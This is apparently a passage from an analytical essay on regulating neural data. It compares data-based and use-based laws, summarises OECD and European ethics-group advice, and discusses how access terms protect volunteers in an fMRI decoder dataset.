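| EU AI Act | Emotions inferred from biometric data | Covered only if they concern emotions | No, because fatigue isn't an emotion |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Neural data and other data that reveal mental states | Covered | No, because it isn't binding |

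### Whether to regulate the data or the use

Advocates of neural data laws argue that brain data are unlike any other kind. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste point out that brain data can reveal memories, emotions and illness, and may help to forecast a person's future health or behaviour. The data also include involuntary activity that the person may not be aware of. International law protects freedom of thought absolutely, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste conclude that data from which someone could infer thoughts should have the same protection.

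The argument from freedom of thought is too broad because it also applies to diaries, private messages and search histories. People can infer thoughts from these too, and for most people they currently reveal far more than EEG does. The argument that brain activity is involuntary is better, since someone can decide not to type an embarrassing search but can't easily suppress a P300 response to a familiar face. However, this argument also applies to a quickening heartbeat or a widening pupil.

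Privacy law professor Daniel Solove starts from that overlap in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026). He accepts that the law should protect neural data but considers this far from sufficient. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, as Szoszkiewicz and Yuste would. His larger objection is that companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from data unrelated to neurons. He wants lawmakers to radically rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

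The eyelid camera example supports Solove's argument. The two devices do the same thing from the driver's point of view, so it is hard to see why California should ban one and allow the other.

The best argument for narrow neural data laws is that they can pass when broader privacy bills fail. General privacy reform has stalled in Congress, and Newsom vetoed even a ban on selling sensitive data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that legislators had passed every neural data measure so far unanimously or almost unanimously. That may be partly because few businesses depended on the data yet. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes neurotechnology as something few Californians have used. If the industry's small size helped these measures pass, a narrow law is easier to pass now than it will be once the industry has grown. The risk is that legislators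 who pass one will consider the problem solved.

Researchers have a different complaint about laws that single out brain data. A laboratory studying how people understand grammar may hold the same kind of recording as an insurer looking for early dementia. If the law depends on where the data came from, both face the same restrictions. The opinion article *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that laws based on use would protect basic researchers without stalling science.

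A use-based law would treat the headset and the camera alike, which also answers Solove's objection. But it takes effect only after a recording has been made and misused, and a customer whose insurer misuses one may never find out why the premium went up. Restrictions on collection prevent this by stopping the recording from being made. They seem most justified where people can't realistically refuse, as at work or in custody. AB 1883 mixes the two approaches by restricting collection, but only by employers.

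Ienca proposes different rules depending on what someone is trying to learn. Decoding what a person is currently thinking or perceiving would require their informed consent for a specific purpose. For example, if a patient agreed to use a decoder that speaks for them in conversation, the clinic would need new consent to use it for anything else. He would also authorise decoders of attempted speech more readily than semantic decoders.

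One proposal would apply rules like those in data protection law to inferences about traits, risks or fatigue. An organisation would have to use brain data only for the purpose for which it collected them, and show that the inference was necessary and proportionate. Independent overseers would check that nobody repurposed the data. Whether a person intended to disclose the information can't be the test for these inferences, since people don't intend to reveal that they are tired.

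The driver's headset belongs in the second group, and whether it passes Ienca's tests depends on how it is used. An alarm that wakes a driver who is falling asleep could pass. Sending every score to a manager is harder to justify, because the alarm can prevent the accident without it. Keeping the scores for appraisals would fail the tests.

Ienca treats mental privacy as a right that regulators must balance against other interests, whereas Szoszkiewicz and Yuste appeal to an absolute freedom, which no other interest can outweigh. If a headset that scores drivers' fatigue prevented fatal crashes, Ienca's approach could allow some version of it over a driver's objection. An absolute right would forbid overriding the objection, but only if a fatigue score reveals thoughts, which would have to be settled first.

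### Advice from the OECD and the European Group on Ethics

Regulators who want to judge each use separately will need to know what companies do with the data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, studied this in a paper published in October 2026. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries took part. They generally sorted their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, ancillary data such as device records, and "inferred data", which could include conclusions about a person's emotions. The companies therefore already separate inferred data from other data, a distinction that most state laws handle poorly.

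The OECD's analysts recommended rules that depend on the context, purpose and risk, because they concluded that one set of rules wouldn't suit every company. They also want governments to clarify how the law classifies neurodata and who is responsible when data pass from one organisation to another. In the driver's case, the second clarification would settle whether the headset maker or the haulage company is responsible for a wrong score.

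Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, pointed out that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with data protection authorities. This matters for Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's proposal to treat all neurotechnology as medical. The proposal would bring consumer headsets under existing regulation, but device regulators mainly check whether a product is safe and works. They could approve a headset whose data is later used to dismiss someone unfairly.

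Genser would treat neural data and everything inferred from them as sensitive from the start, rather than assessing each use first. Britain's data protection regulator hopes to consult the public on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, thinks a focus on data is too narrow. In its September 2026 statement, *Governing neuro-AI*, the group asks policymakers to look at whole "infrastructures", meaning the devices, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that collect brain data and act on them. It is particularly concerned about systems that continuously adapt to a person and influence them in a loop.

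The haulage company could build a simple loop of this kind by connecting the headset to its scheduling software. Drivers with low fatigue scores would get longer routes, which would tire them, and drivers who needed the money might learn to use caffeine to keep their scores low. A data protection officer who examined only the score would miss most of this. The group accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed, and says regulation should be proportionate to what systems can do now and what they may plausibly do later.

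### Access to research recordings

Researchers who share brain recordings often set their own rules. Cephalonauts One, an fMRI dataset of people listening to French podcasts, is intended for training decoders. Collas and colleagues host it on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, and require users to accept the terms, request access and wait for approval.

The terms prohibit trying to re-identify the volunteers, contacting them, or providing information that links their recordings to protected medical information. The volunteers gave informed consent for their data to be shared.

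Requiring people to apply for access mostly creates a record of who has the data. For another dataset hosted by Hugging Face, applicants provide an email address and a username, promise not to share the data or use them for harmful purposes, and wait three to five business days. A reviewer could reject an applicant who gave no credible reason. But an email address doesn't prove who someone is, and a person who plans to break the terms can still agree to them.

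The legal form of the terms makes some difference to enforcement. MICCAI's *Licensing Data Ethics Policy* (2026), a guide from a medical imaging conference, explains that a licence, unlike a data use agreement, is a one-way declaration that binds users automatically. When a university signs a data use agreement on behalf of its staff, the people sharing the data can complain to the university. They may not know whom to sue when an anonymous user has clicked "accept".

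Once someone has downloaded the recordings, the hosts can withdraw access but can't retrieve the copies. A user could also train a decoder and pass it on without sharing any recordings. The baseline decoder for Cephalonauts One needs less than 8 GB of graphics memory, so an approved user could run it on a home computer.

Collas and colleagues describe restrictions that protect the three volunteers but not other people a decoder could affect. The podcasts come from a public radio station, so someone with a scanner could play the same episodes to a new person, who may never have heard of the dataset, and try to align that person's brain activity with the volunteers'.

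Dataset owners could add a term that forbids using any decoder trained on the recordings without the consent of the person it decodes. They would rarely discover a breach, but the term would give them grounds to act when they did. They could also keep the recordings on their own servers, let approved researchers run programs there, and check any output before it leaves. This would give owners much more control than the term alone, but it would also mean more work for them and slower research for everyone else.
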